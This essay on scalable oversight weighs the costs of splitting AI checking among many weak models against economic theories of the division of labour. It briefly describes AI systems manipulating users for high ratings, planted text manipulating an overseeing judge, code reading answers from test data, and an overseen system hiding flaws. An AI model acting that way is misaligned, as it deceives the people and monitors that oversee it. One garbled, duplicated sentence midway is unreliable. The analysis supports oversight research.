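# Coordination costs and the limits of dividing AI oversight among many weak models

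## What it means to split oversight among weak models

Scalable oversight covers methods by which a weak overseer, meaning a person or AI model less capable than the system that produced the work, can reliably judge work it could not judge unaided. That work usually comes from an AI model and might be a computer program or a long piece of research. One family of these methods splits a large checking task into pieces small enough for weak overseers, then combines their answers into a judgement of the whole.

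Researchers have used the term "scalable oversight" in two somewhat different senses. In 2016 Dario Amodei and colleagues used it for the problem of making good use of limited human oversight while training a model, as Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026) recount in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*. Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, used it for the problem of supervising systems that may outperform their supervisors at most of the skills a task requires. Splitting the work is a fairly obvious remedy for the shortage of attention in the first problem, but a much less obvious one for the shortage of ability in the second.

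### Why one overseer may not be enough

Human reviewers' attention is already short. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that, as of May 2026, Claude models wrote more than 80% of the code merged into the company's codebase, and the typical engineer was merging eight times as much code per day as in 2024. Anthropic rightly warns that line counts overstate the gain in productivity, but a reviewer has to read the lines whether or not they are productive. Bodkin and colleagues argue that the volume of AI output threatens to overwhelm human oversight long before its difficulty does. Maja Trębacz's talk *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* similarly argues that people's ability to verify code should grow as quickly as AI systems' ability to produce it.

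A shortage of ability is harder to deal with. Bowman and colleagues illustrate it with medical advice. A large language model has absorbed more medical research than any one clinician, but also a lot of outdated and debunked research and uninformed social media posts. Suppose people with no medical training must get only sound advice from it without consulting a doctor. They can rate its answers, but their ratings will depend partly on how convincing the answers look to them, so a model that learns from those ratings learns to be convincing. Hiring more lay raters does not help much, because none of them has the medical knowledge.

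Overseers also can't always wait to see how a decision turns out. In *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*, Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018) describe some tasks, such as setting economic policy and securing a large computer network, as "beyond human scale". Results may eventually show whether a decision was good, but years too late to use for training. A system that maximises a quicker substitute, such as user satisfaction scores, may do so by manipulating users into giving high ratings.

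If the overseer's attention is the limit, a developer can replace one large judgement with many small ones by running as many copies of a cheap model as the budget allows. If ability is the limit, splitting the work relies on the more ambitious hope that a question too hard for the overseer can be broken into questions it can answer. For example, a layperson cannot tell whether a treatment plan is sound, but can perhaps check that the trial it cites exists and that the dose in the plan matches the dose in the trial. It is unclear whether enough of these checks would establish that the plan is sound.

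The reason to use weak overseers, rather than have one strong model check another, is trust. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) lists as a core research gap that nobody has verified whether the AI systems doing the overseeing are aligned, meaning that they pursue the goals their developers intend. Weakness does not make a model trustworthy, but it plausibly leaves the model less able to deceive the people who test it. Several proposals therefore pair people with weaker models that they have somewhat better grounds to trust.

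### Iterated amplification, step by step

Iterated amplification is the best-known procedure for building large judgements out of small ones. Christiano and colleagues proposed it as a way to train a model on questions that no person can answer directly. It involves a human expert, H, and a model in training, X. One round goes as follows.

1. H receives a question and thinks of a subquestion whose answer would help.
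2. A copy of X answers the subquestion. H then asks another, which may depend on the first answer, and so on for a fixed number of subquestions.
3. H reads all the answers and composes an answer to the original question.
4. X trains on the original question and H's final answer, so that it learns to give that answer directly, without asking anything.

The improved X then replaces the old copies, and the cycle repeats. Christiano and colleagues write Amplify<sup>H</sup>(X) for the team of H and several copies of X. The method works only as long as this team does better than X alone, since X is always learning to imitate the team. To save H's time, a second model learns to imitate how H chooses subquestions and combines answers, and this model produces most of the training data.

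At the start, X answers at random, so it can't help H, and H can answer only the questions H could have answered alone. X learns those easy answers. H can then split slightly harder questions into easy ones that X can answer. X learns the answers to the harder questions too, and the range of questions it can handle gradually widens.

In one test task, for example, H must find where a particular item ends up after a fixed shuffle of 64 items is repeated twenty times. H can only look up the effect of a single shuffle, but can find the answer by combining the answers to two simpler questions. H first asks where the item lands after ten shuffles, then asks where an item starting from that position lands after ten more. Each question about ten shuffles splits into two about five, and so on until only single shuffles remain. In symbols, with σ for the shuffle, σ<sup>2k</sup>(x) = σ<sup>k</sup>(σ<sup>k</sup>(x)).

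On five tasks of this kind, amplification trained X almost as quickly as ordinary training on the correct answers did, using about twice the computation per question. It needed tens of thousands of example decompositions, while ordinary training needed tens of millions of correct answers. However, a hand-written program played H instead of a person, and the tasks had a known correct way to split them. Christiano and colleagues say the experiments give no evidence about whether people can decompose interesting real-world tasks.

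The amplification paper only sketches a realistic case, comparing two designs for a public transit system. Subquestions about usefulness, cost and possible risks divide further into questions such as likely ridership and the price of comparable projects. Somebody must then decide how much inconvenience to one group of passengers a given saving is worth. That decision is part of integration, which means combining the answers to the pieces into a judgement of the whole, and it is very different from combining two shuffles. In amplification nobody writes down what counts as a good answer. The standard exists only in how H chooses questions and weighs the replies, so a scheme that divides everything except the weighing leaves much of the judging undivided.

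Christiano and colleagues compare this to organising a team of people, and argue that copies of X are easier to organise. The copies have no politics or conflicting interests, and they can work one after another when a task does not allow parallel work. Most importantly, the collaboration need not be efficient: if ten copies together do 10% better than one, X can still learn from them. This last point depends on amplification being a *training* method. Once X has learned to give the team's answers directly, the developer discards the structure of subquestions. As *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) points out, much work on scalable oversight uses it to produce training signals, whereas after deployment the overseer is often a person deciding whether to accept one answer. A standing panel of overseers that checks each new piece of work has to be organised every time, so using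 ten judges for a 10% improvement may not be worthwhile.

### HCH and the factored cognition hypothesis

If amplification worked perfectly and went on indefinitely, X would approximate a very large team of copies of H. The idealised form of that team is called HCH, a recursive acronym for "Humans Consulting HCH". In HCH, a person receives a question and may put sub-questions to copies of themselves, who may consult further copies in the same way, forming a tree. Recursive decomposition means splitting a question into sub-questions, splitting those again where necessary, and combining the answers back up the tree. A leaf is a sub-question that somebody answers without splitting it further, and the depth is the number of levels of splitting between the original question and the leaves.

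HCH becomes a specific scheme only when someone defines who the person is, how long each copy has to think, and what messages the copies may exchange. The questions must also get smaller as they move down the tree. If each copy passes its question on unchanged, the tree grows forever without any copy working on the question.

*Factored Cognition*, by the research non-profit Ought, illustrates this with a thought experiment. A person has fifteen minutes to answer a question in an unfamiliar field of physics, and can delegate up to 100 tasks to fast copies of themselves, who also have fifteen minutes each. If each copy has 100 copies to delegate to as well, the tree contains 10,101 people and about 2,500 hours of thought, which is more than a year of full-time work. How much they can achieve is an open question, because each person works for only fifteen minutes and remembers only their own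 part.

The optimistic view, called the factored cognition hypothesis, is that people can accomplish any task, or at least any task of the kind that matters, by splitting it recursively until each piece is small enough for one person to handle in a short time. In Ought's version, the contributions are "small and mostly context-free", and the contributors do not know the big picture.

Two points in *AGISF Week 4*, a summary of one session of a 2023 course on AI safety, give reason to doubt decomposition. The first is that some tasks are inherently serial. This limits speed but doesn't rule out decomposition, since copies can work in sequence. The second is a 1999 chess game in which Garry Kasparov beat "The World", a large crowd of amateurs guided by strong players. The game is weak evidence about decomposition, because everyone in the crowd looked at the same position and voted on a move,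 and nobody divided the position into subquestions.

A problem from halfway through a mathematics textbook is, to my mind's eye of any reader who has tried one, a more awkward case.

A problem from halfway through a mathematics textbook is harder to divide. A student who reaches it has spent weeks learning the concepts it requires. No copy in the tree has more than fifteen minutes, so the copies would have to write those concepts down and pass them around as messages, and it is unclear how well that can work.

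The hypothesis also combines the claim that a good decomposition exists with the claim that people in the tree can find it without yet knowing the answer. Oversight can sometimes work under weaker assumptions than either, because the work already exists and the overseers only need to check it piece by piece, rather than produce it that way. Often somebody has already listed what to check.

### A replication with 116 criteria

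One such case comes from PaperBench, a benchmark that tests whether AI systems can replicate published AI research. A submission consists mainly of code, and a rubric breaks the question of whether the replication succeeded into a tree of smaller questions. The leaves are yes-or-no criteria, which might include whether the code uses the original paper's training settings, and human experts have graded each one. In *Sharding Prevents LLM Oversight Failures and Adversarial Exploitation*, Akinwande, Kolter and Nayebi (2026) had language models judge one submission with 116 leaves.

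A single judge can read the submission and return all 116 verdicts. Four judges can each read the whole submission and return about 30 verdicts, or 116 judges can each read it and return one. These arrangements differ in grain, which is how much of the task one overseer receives, and in decision load, which is how many verdicts one model call must return.

In all of them, each judge sees all the evidence but answers only some of the questions, which Akinwande and colleagues call sharding. Four judges could instead divide the evidence, with one reading the data-processing code, another the training code and so on. Christiano and colleagues describe this kind of division for a hundred-page design document that is too long for one person. The human, H, looks at small parts of it and tries to reach questions that depend on isolated facts. Or each of the four judges could grade the entire submission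 against the entire list.

| Four judges, 116 criteria | Each judge reads | Each judge returns | Integration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dividing the questions | The whole submission | About 30 verdicts | Collect the verdicts |
| Dividing the evidence | About a quarter of it | Findings on whichever criteria that part bears on | Reconcile findings where a criterion depends on several parts |
| Same question to all | The whole submission | 116 verdicts | Vote or average on each criterion |

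These arrangements all use several judges, but they address different weaknesses. Dividing the questions helps when a judge has too many decisions to make, and dividing the evidence helps when it has too much to read. Asking every judge the same question reduces neither load, but it helps when the judges make independent mistakes that a vote can cancel out. Copies of one model tend to go wrong on the same items, so their agreement is weak evidence. Recursive decomposition can mix these arrangements, since a subquestion may come with all of the material or only a part. A result for one arrangement therefore does not carry over to the others without further argument.

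### The question of grain

Smaller pieces make each overseer's job easier but add to coordination cost, which is all the extra work and error that comes from dividing a task: repeated reading, messages, planning, reconciliation and mistakes at handoffs. In the replication example, if the submission is E tokens long (tokens are the word fragments in which models process text) and each judge takes g of the 116 criteria, the panel reads about (116/g) × E tokens of submission. Going from four judges to 116 multiplies the reading by 29.

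Integration takes little work in this example, because the rubric fixes in advance how the verdicts combine. It takes much more in the transit comparison, where a finer split leaves more partial answers to weigh against one another, and a ridership forecast may rest on assumptions about fares that the person estimating costs never saw. A finer split can therefore increase the work of oversight even when the pieces hardly interact, and when they do interact, it can also make the combined judgement worse.

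Bodkin and colleagues know of no documented case in which a leading AI company has used a scalable oversight protocol in production, so the evidence on this trade-off comes mostly from theory, experiments and systems built for other purposes. The economists Gary Becker and Kevin Murphy studied a similar trade-off in human work and argued that the cost of coordinating specialists usually limits the division of labour more than the size of the market does. For oversight, the corresponding questions are whether there is a best size for the pieces, below which further splitting does more harm than good, and whether that size depends mainly on the overseer's ability, the cost of rereading or the dependencies between parts of the work.

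## Becker and Murphy's model of how far to divide labour

In *The Division of Labor, Coordination Costs, and Knowledge*, Becker and Murphy (1992) asked what limits how far workers specialise. Adam Smith's answer was the extent of the market, because a village, for example, has too few customers to keep a full-time violin maker busy. Becker and Murphy accepted that small markets sometimes limit specialisation, but gave more weight to coordination costs and the amount of general knowledge available. Their model is simple enough to set out in full, which makes it easier to see which parts apply to a panel of AI overseers.

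### Building the model

The economy in the model produces a single good, and producing it takes a continuum of tasks, meaning infinitely many of them, laid out along a line from 0 to 1. Becker and Murphy chose a continuum because people can nearly always cut a job more finely. Some labour economists study labour supply, some of those study only the labour supply of married women, and so on. Every task has to be done, so total output Y equals output on whichever task has the least:

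Y = min Y(s), over all tasks s from 0 to 1

Economists call this a Leontief production function. A workshop with a hundred pin shafts and ten pin heads can make ten pins.

All workers start out identical. A team of n workers divides the line evenly, so each takes 1/n of the tasks. Each worker has one unit of time, and therefore has n times as much time for each task as somebody who does the whole job alone. The worker can spend that time either on learning to do the task better (T<sub>h</sub>) or on doing it (T<sub>w</sub>). Output on the task is

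Y(s) = dH<sup>γ</sup> × T<sub>h</sub><sup>θ</sup> × T<sub>w</sub>

Here H is general knowledge, γ measures how much general knowledge raises the payoff to learning, θ measures how quickly skill grows with learning time, and d is a constant. The best plan always puts the same share of the time, θ/(1+θ), into learning. Output on a task then grows with total time raised to the power 1+θ, because a worker with twice the time works for twice as long and is also more skilled. Each task gets n units of time, so the whole team produces AH<sup>γ</sup>n<sup>1+θ</sup>, where A collects the constants. Dividing by the n members gives output per worker:

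B = AH<sup>γ</sup>n<sup>θ</sup>

If this were all, output per worker would rise with every new member and the best team would include everybody in the market. Becker and Murphy therefore subtract a coordination cost per worker, C = λn<sup>β</sup>, where λ sets the level of the cost and β sets how fast it grows with the size of the team. Net output per worker is

y = AH<sup>γ</sup>n<sup>θ</sup> − λn<sup>β</sup>

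A slightly larger team raises the benefit at the rate θAH<sup>γ</sup>n<sup>θ−1</sup> and the cost at the rate βλn<sup>β−1</sup>. The best team size, n∗, is where these two rates are equal. Collecting the powers of n on one side gives n<sup>β−θ</sup> = θAH<sup>γ</sup>/βλ, and so

n∗ = (θAH<sup>γ</sup> / βλ)<sup>1/(β−θ)</sup>

This is a maximum only if β is greater than θ, that is, if coordination costs grow faster with team size than the gains from specialising do. The market also has to contain at least n∗ workers. If it contains fewer, everybody joins one team and the size of the market sets the limit, as Smith argued.

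### A worked example

Suppose that AH<sup>γ</sup> = 1, θ = 0.5, β = 1 and λ = 0.05. Then n∗ = (0.5/0.05)<sup>2</sup> = 100.

| Workers in the team | Output per worker | Coordination cost per worker | Net output per worker |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.05 | 0.95 |
| 25 | 5 | 1.25 | 3.75 |
| 100 | 10 | 5 | 5 |
| 225 | 15 | 11.25 | 3.75 |
| 361 | 19 | 18.05 | 0.95 |
| 400 | 20 | 20 | 0 |

With 361 workers, each nets exactly what a person working alone would. With 400, coordination uses up everything the team makes, even though output per worker before subtracting coordination is twice what it is at the best size. The peak is fairly flat. A team of 50, half the best size, nets 4.57 per worker, and a team of 200, twice the best size, nets 4.14. Both are within a fifth of the maximum net output per worker.

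Halving λ to 0.025 raises n∗ to 400 and net output to 10 per worker, but coordination still takes half of what each worker produces. At the best team size, coordination's share is θ/β whatever the values of λ and H. A lower λ makes a larger team worthwhile, and the extra coordination that team needs brings the share back to θ/β. A large coordination share is therefore not enough to show that a team has divided its work too finely.

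The formula is much less useful for calculating an actual team size, because n∗ is very sensitive to the exponents. Raising θ from 0.5 to 0.6 in this example moves the best size from 100 to about 500. Nobody is likely to know θ that precisely for human workers, let alone for AI overseers.

### Pediatricians, historians and pins

Becker and Murphy observe that most pediatricians in a city do not specialise in particular childhood diseases. Specialising would teach them more about a disease, but parents often don't know what is wrong with their child, so they would have to take the child to several specialists, who would then have to coordinate the care. Some pediatricians do specialise in liver disease and cancer, which take a great deal of knowledge to detect and treat. Somebody looking for an unknown flaw in a computer program has much the same problem as the parents. Having an expert on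 each kind of flaw helps only if something sends the right part of the program to the right expert, or if every expert looks at the whole program.

Their example of historians concerns where to divide the work. A historian who studied only a few years would know those years better, but would constantly need colleagues' work on the years before and after. Specialising in longer, more self-contained periods requires less coordination, to the extent that history is what Herbert Simon called near-decomposable, with strong interactions inside each period and weak ones between periods. The formal model assumes that all tasks depend on one another to the same degree, so it can address how many pieces to make but not which ones.

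Becker and Murphy dispute Smith's claim that the size of the market limits specialisation. If it did, two people in the same city would rarely have the same specialty, since they could both gain by splitting it between them. Yet any large city has many pediatricians, copy editors and translators with nearly identical skills. Becker and Murphy apply the same reasoning to Smith's pin factory, where workers specialised in drawing out the wire, straightening it or cutting it. England had several such factories, and they didn't merge to specialise further. If merging would have cost more than it gained, then the cost of coordination was the limit.

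Becker and Murphy admit that a defender of Smith could explain their examples by saying that the pins differed in quality or that each factory served its own local market. They reply that Smith's examples have the same weakness. Cities have more specialists than small towns, but this may be because city markets are larger or because people who live close together find it easier to coordinate. We therefore can't tell from these examples whether market size or coordination limits the division of human labour. Market size hardly limits the division of labour among AI overseers, because copies of a model are not scarce. Unless something else makes further splitting unattractive, the best panel would have one overseer for every question anybody can think of.

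### From workers to copies of a model

The gain from specialising, θ, is the part of the model that transfers worst. Becker and Murphy's workers begin identical and become different by learning, whereas copies of one model stay identical. A copy that has judged ten thousand questions about data loading is no better at the next one unless a developer retrains it. Without learning, θ is zero and increasing n only raises the cost in the formula for net output, so the best team has one member. A developer could restore θ by training separate versions of a model for different kinds of check and then copying each version freely, but most proposals for panels of overseers do not involve this.

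If dividing the work among identical copies helps, the gain must come from another source. *Local Work, Global Progress* (2026), a theory of collaboration among AI agents, attributes it to smaller requests, which are easier, so several agents can solve a task that overwhelms one. In its robot-routing test, three agents found collision-free plans in every run, and their plans were better than those of one agent controlling all the robots. Similarly, in the replication example, a judge with a single criterion can give it more attention than a judge that must return 116 verdicts at once.

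The benefit of more attention per item is limited, because no judge can be right more than 100% of the time, but Becker and Murphy's n<sup>θ</sup> rises without limit. In *Organizing Intelligence*, Imas, Koh and Legg (2026) use a more realistic curve that flattens, in a model of firms that employ people and AI agents. In their numerical example, dividing work can multiply output per worker by at most about 5.8, and a team of six already multiplies it by about 4.5.

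Becker and Murphy also have a different goal from a developer's. They maximise output *per worker*, since a worker who joins one team is lost to another. A developer with one submission to check wants a reliable verdict at a reasonable total cost, and has no reason to maximise accuracy per copy. Suppose that a single judge's mistakes on a submission would cost $10 on average, that this loss falls in proportion to the number of verdicts each judge must return, and that reading the submission costs 10 cents per judge. If n judges split the verdicts evenly, the total cost in dollars is 10/n + 0.1n. This is lowest with ten judges, at $2, while one judge or a hundred would cost $10.10. If the submission were four times as long, the cheapest panel would have five judges.

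These figures are invented, and the assumption that mistakes fall in proportion to the load is generous. But they show that an intermediate panel size can be best even though no member learns anything. The best size rises as mistakes become more serious and falls as the material gets longer.

The Leontief assumption also holds for some kinds of oversight. If a single undetected flaw makes a program unsafe, the review is only as good as its weakest part. In a grading scheme that averages many verdicts, one bad verdict matters less. Becker and Murphy say that much weaker assumptions about how much tasks depend on each other would lead to similar results, so this difference probably matters less than the loss of θ.

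In Becker and Murphy's model, coordination costs come from several problems. Workers shirk more when each gets a smaller share of what the team makes. A worker whose task is essential can hold up the others by demanding a larger share. Separate tasks may fail to fit together, and workers may mislead one another. *An Economy of AI Agents* (2025) argues that the obstacles that stop human firms from growing without bound seem intrinsic to humans and not to AI. Imas and colleagues note that copies of a model have the same weights, can pass on their complete working state, and can pursue a common objective. They say only that AI agents *need not* have the human limits, and treat whether they do as an empirical question.

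Shirking in the original sense disappears, since no copy receives a share of anything. A judge may still return a plausible verdict without examining the evidence properly, but there is no obvious reason for this to get worse as the panel grows. It is probably more likely when one call has to return 116 verdicts than when it returns one. If so, careless judging is a reason to divide the work more finely, whereas shirking in Becker and Murphy's model is a reason to divide it less.

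Hold-up also means something different here. Copies cannot bargain, but dividing the questions gives each judge sole control over some of them. If text planted in the submission manipulates one judge into passing a bad item, no other judge is checking that item. A common objective makes a firm easier to run, but overseers that share an objective with the system they are supposed to check may let its mistakes through.

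Misleading communication remains about as much of a problem when copies of a model replace people. Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The Collaboration Tax*, gave two copies of the same model half of the information each, on problems that one copy could usually solve with all of it. The copies exchanged messages until one of them gave a final answer. Across 32 tasks and 11 models, the weakest models lost roughly half of their solo success, and more capable models lost less. In failed attempts, the copies often asserted facts that neither half contained, or answered without combining the two halves. This coordination cost arose without any conflict of interest. However, the experiment only compares two copies with one, so it cannot show how fast the cost grows with n, which is what β measures.

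The last coordination cost is repeated reading, which occurs when the same context is sent to agents repeatedly. *Token Economics for LLM Agents* (2026) classes this, along with keeping agents' information synchronised and forcing their messages into a rigid format, as internal transaction costs to weigh against the gains from specialisation. Repeated reading is much easier to measure than anything on Becker and Murphy's list, because it can be counted in tokens.

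### Whether better overseers should get smaller pieces

In the model, the best team size n∗ rises with general knowledge H. In the worked example, doubling AH<sup>γ</sup> raises it from 100 to 400, as halving λ did. Becker and Murphy use this to explain why specialisation has grown over time. Probably no more than 15% of physicians in the nineteenth century were specialists, compared with over 75% of American physicians by the time they wrote. British engineers had a society for civil engineers in 1818, added one for mechanical engineers in 1847, and had one for electrical engineers by 1871.

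Applied to oversight, Becker and Murphy's model predicts that more capable overseers should divide the work more finely. This prediction needs testing, and there is reason to doubt it. In their model, general knowledge makes learning a specialty more worthwhile, but copies of an AI model do not learn specialties.

Imas and colleagues reach a different result with an example in which output per worker is the team's competence multiplied by a function of its size. The best size is φ/(1−c) − 1, where c is the members' ability to coordinate and φ is the strength of the gain from dividing work. With φ = 1.75 and c = 0.75, the best team has six members. Making the members better at coding or writing raises output by the same proportion at every size, so six remains the best size. Raising c to 0.9 increases the best size to about 16, and once c reaches 1 there is no best size.

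The two models give different results because they treat coordination costs differently. Becker and Murphy subtract an amount that does not depend on how capable the workers are, so it is a smaller share of output for more productive workers. In Imas and colleagues' example, coordination takes a percentage of output, so a more competent team loses more to it. Panels of overseers plausibly face both kinds of cost. Rereading a submission takes about the same number of tokens however capable the judge is, while a garbled handoff can ruin good work as easily as mediocre work.

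*Organizational Economics with Cognitive Costs* (Garicano and Prat, 2011), a survey of work on organisations whose members have limited attention, describes an older model, published by John Geanakoplos and Paul Milgrom in 1991, in which the best number of managers first rises and then falls as managers become more able. Managers who achieve little are not worth their wages, while a few very able managers can find all the available savings. This model may be closer to the case of AI judges, whose accuracy has a ceiling. In the dollar example, if a better judge's mistakes on the whole submission would cost $2.50 instead of $10, the best panel size falls from ten judges to five.

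On the other hand, Sun and colleagues found that more capable models lose less when combining information. In Becker and Murphy's terms, λ falls as H rises, which favours finer division for a reason outside their model. This could matter a lot when overseers each see part of the evidence and have to talk to one another, but it matters much less when each sees everything and answers separate questions. The prediction might therefore hold for one way of dividing the work and fail for the other, and only experiments that vary both the judge and how finely the work is divided can show whether it does.

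### Where the coordination cost comes from

The main objection to Becker and Murphy's model is that it assumes the coordination cost C(n). Dessein and Santos (2006) point out in *Adaptive Organizations* that the model doesn't explain where coordination costs come from and includes no communication between workers. This makes the model too easy to fit. If λ and β can take any values, nearly any amount of specialisation is optimal for some pair of them. In the pin factory example, the only evidence that merging the factories would have been costly is that they did not merge. A useful theory of how finely to divide labour has to derive the coordination cost from something that can be observed separately, as several later models do.

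In *The Firm as a Communication Network* (Bolton and Dewatripont, 1994), the cost is the time it takes to absorb information that others send. People can cut that time by specialising in one type of information, and working together is efficient when this saving is larger than the cost of communicating. In an efficient network, individuals delegate to subordinates only if they are overloaded themselves.

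Garicano and Prat illustrate the costs with a batch of four items, each taking one unit of time to read. One person finishes the batch in four units. If two people instead read two items each and send reports to a third, who reads both, the batch takes six units of work and still takes four units of time from start to finish. But nobody is busy for more than two units, so the team can accept new batches twice as often as one person could. Bolton and Dewatripont's network has this form because new batches keep arriving and the aim is to process as many as possible. If the aim is to finish a single batch quickly, it is best for two people to read two items each and for one of them then to read the other's report, which takes three units of time and five units of work.

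Even in this small case, the best division depends on whether the organisation wants speed, volume or low total effort. The same must be true of oversight. A company that reviews thousands of code changes a day may want a different panel from one deciding whether a single model is safe to release. Neither arrangement of the four items makes the reading more accurate, so on its own this theory supports splitting the work only when one overseer has too much to do.

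Luis Garicano's 2000 model of knowledge hierarchies divides work by difficulty. Production workers learn to solve common problems and pass the ones they can't solve to managers, who specialise in harder and rarer ones. This saves the time of the most knowledgeable people. Oversight can be divided the same way, with a cheap model judging most items and a stronger model or a person handling the rest. Unlike Becker and Murphy's tasks, the problems in Garicano's model are independent, so workers don't have to combine their solutions.

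Workers in Garicano's model recognise when a problem is too hard for them, but a weak overseer often fails to detect this and may accept a wrong but convincing answer instead of escalating it. The saving in expert time is real only to the extent that the overseer escalates the right items, and a developer would have to measure this before relying on the arrangement.

Dessein and Santos raise the most serious difficulty for the idea that dependence between tasks always limits how finely people can divide them. In their model, each worker observes local news about a task and wants to adapt to it. Workers on the other tasks need to fit their actions to this worker's, but messages between workers get through only with probability p. Giving a worker more tasks loses some of the gains from specialisation, but lets the worker coordinate those tasks perfectly.

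The best each worker can do is to move part of the way from the agreed plan towards what the news calls for. With n tasks and t of them per worker, that part is

φ / (φ + κ(n − t)(1 − p))

where φ is now the importance of adapting and κ is the importance of fitting the tasks together. With twelve tasks, one task per worker, no communication, and φ equal to κ, each worker goes only a twelfth of the way. As κ rises, the fraction falls towards zero and everybody keeps to the plan. Nobody then needs to hear from anybody else, because everybody's actions are predictable, and the organisation can specialise as finely as it likes. An assembly line works in this way: its tasks depend on one another completely, and each worker does very little.

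This happens only if adapting is not too important. When φ is above a certain threshold, stronger dependence between tasks leads to broader jobs, as Becker and Murphy would expect, and in the limit one worker does everything. An earlier version, *The Demand for Coordination* (Dessein and Santos, 2003), concludes that the main limit on the division of labour is how much discretion employees have, and that the importance of coordination matters less. Their evidence is fairly thin. In a study they cite of Japanese and American firms, workers with more interdependent tasks were more specialised, but the relationship was significant only at the 10% level.

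A grading rubric is a plan of this kind. The 116 criteria in the replication example concern closely connected pieces of code, but the judges don't need to talk to one another because the rubric specifies in advance what each should check. This also means the judges cannot adapt. If the judge who checks the training settings notices that the program reads its answers from the test data, and no criterion covers this, the judge has nowhere to report it. That may be acceptable when grading replications, but it is much less acceptable when the overseen system might be hiding something, because the rubric's author could not have known which criteria to include.

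For that case, Dessein and Santos's model favours fewer overseers with broader jobs and good communication. It also gives some reason to be wary of compromises such as a finely divided panel with a short discussion at the end. In the model, organisations that are only somewhat adaptive tend to do worse than either very rigid or very adaptive ones, unless the disadvantages of broadening a job rise steeply as it grows.

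## Simon and Ostrom on dividing a system into modules

Becker and Murphy treat all tasks as equally dependent on one another, but in real work some tasks usually depend on each other more than others do. Someone checking how a program cleans its data needs to know how it loads the data, but may not need to know how it draws its charts. Two ways of dividing such a job among the same number of people can therefore require very different amounts of coordination.

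### Near-decomposability

The economist and political scientist Herbert Simon set out the standard account of uneven dependence in *The Architecture of Complexity* (1962). The table illustrates the idea with six checks on a program, three on its data (A1 to A3) and three on how it trains a model (B1 to B3). The numbers, which are invented, show how much someone making one check needs to know about another, from 0 for nothing to 10 for a great deal.

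| | A1 | A2 | A3 | B1 | B2 | B3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | – | 10 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| A2 | 10 | – | 10 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| A3 | 10 | 10 | – | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| B1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | – | 10 | 10 |
| B2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 10 | – | 10 |
| B3 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 10 | 10 | – |

If one overseer makes the A checks and another makes the B checks, the division cuts two links, with a total strength of 2. If one overseer instead takes A1, A2 and B1 and the other takes the rest, each still has three checks, but the division cuts six links, with a total strength of 42. If we spread the same total dependence evenly over all fifteen pairs, as Becker and Murphy in effect do, every even split would cut links with a total strength of about 37.

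A third overseer would have to take a check out of one of the groups. This would cut at least two strong links and raise the total from 2 to 22. Coordination costs therefore stay low until a group is split, and then they jump. As a result, the best number of overseers is less sensitive to assumptions about the gains from finer division than it is in Becker and Murphy's formula, and two remains the best number over a fairly wide range of those assumptions.

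Simon calls a system nearly decomposable when the links between its parts are weak but not negligible. His example is a building with perfectly insulated outside walls, well-insulated walls between rooms, and thin partitions that divide each room into cubicles. If every cubicle starts at a different temperature, then after several hours the cubicles in each room have nearly equalised, but the rooms still differ. After several days the whole building is at almost the same temperature. Simon generalised that each subsystem in such a system behaves almost independently of the others in the short run, and depends on them only in an aggregate way in the long run. One thermometer per room is therefore enough to describe the building's long-run behaviour.

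The second proposition makes integration easier when a piece of work is nearly decomposable. The overseer of the data then needs only a short summary from the overseer of the training code, and whoever combines their findings can work from summaries too. But Simon warned that near-decomposability is a strong property that very few conceivable systems have, although he argued that it is common in nature and in human organisations. He also made an exception for the economy, because consumption has strong links to most other sectors. Programs often contain something similar, such as a settings file that every other part reads. The developer has to give such a part to every overseer or accept that one overseer's findings about it will matter to all the rest.

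Simon also uses the example of a safe to show how much work division can remove. The safe has ten dials with a hundred settings each, so a burglar trying combinations blindly would need about fifty billion billion attempts on average. If the safe is faulty and each dial clicks at the right setting, the burglar needs only about five hundred, because each click shows that one dial is right whatever the positions of the others. Some questions in oversight can also be checked separately. For example, a judge can confirm that a program uses the same learning rate as the original paper without looking at anything else. But whether an experiment supports the paper's conclusion depends on many details at once.

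### How a divided search gets stuck

In *Division of Labor, Organizational Coordination and Market Mechanisms in Collective Problem-Solving* (2005), Luigi Marengo and Giovanni Dosi model what happens when people divide a problem that lacks these clicks. A solution in their model consists of several components, each either 0 or 1, and a ranking orders all possible solutions from best to worst. A group divides the components into blocks and gives each block to one unit. A unit can propose any change within its own block, and the group adopts the change if the whole solution ranks at least as high as before.

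Their smallest example has three components and this ranking:

| Solution | Rank |
|---|---|
| 100 | 1 (best) |
| 010 | 2 |
| 110 | 3 |
| 011 | 4 |
| 001 | 5 |
| 000 | 6 |
| 111 | 7 |
| 101 | 8 (worst) |

Suppose three units control one component each and the group starts at 011, which ranks fourth. Only the third unit can improve on this, by switching its component to reach 010, which ranks second. The group is then stuck, because any single switch leads to a lower rank. A switch by the first unit gives 110, which ranks third, a switch by the second gives 000, which ranks sixth, and a switch by the third goes back to 011. The best solution, 100, requires the first two units to switch together, and neither has a reason to switch first.

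The group also always ends at 010 when it starts from 001. It may reach either 010 or 100 from 110, 000, 111 or 101, depending on which unit moves first. Only a group that starts at 100, the best solution, is certain to finish there. But if the system is divided between two units instead of three, with one controlling the first two components and the other controlling the third, the group reaches 100 from every starting point.

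Marengo and Dosi assume that the group compares whole solutions without error and without using any resources. The group can still get stuck because it can choose only among the changes that the units propose, and no unit can propose changing two components that belong to different units. A better judge at the top would therefore not prevent this.

Fine division has an advantage in speed. Marengo and Dosi ran simulations with twelve components on problems that no division can solve perfectly. A group of twelve single-component units improved quickly and was well ahead after 180 steps, but then stopped improving. A single unit that controlled all twelve components kept improving slowly and found the best solution after more than 3,000 steps. On average, each component removed from the largest block halves the search time. A group that will settle for a good solution can therefore save a great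 deal of time by using smaller blocks, especially if the problem is close to decomposable. Brusoni, Marengo and colleagues (2004) reach much the same conclusion about modular design in *The Value and Costs of Modularity*.

Marengo and Dosi argue that strong competition favours groups that divide their work more finely than the problem warrants, because these groups look better at first. A developer who compared panels of overseers over a short trial might choose one that is too finely divided for the same reason.

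More surprisingly, frequent change favoured coarse division even when the problem was fully decomposable. When Marengo and Dosi kept replacing the ranking, groups that did not divide their work at all eventually took over. Every group sooner or later had a very bad solution, and groups that could change many components at once recovered faster. This may matter for overseeing AI systems, which developers update often.

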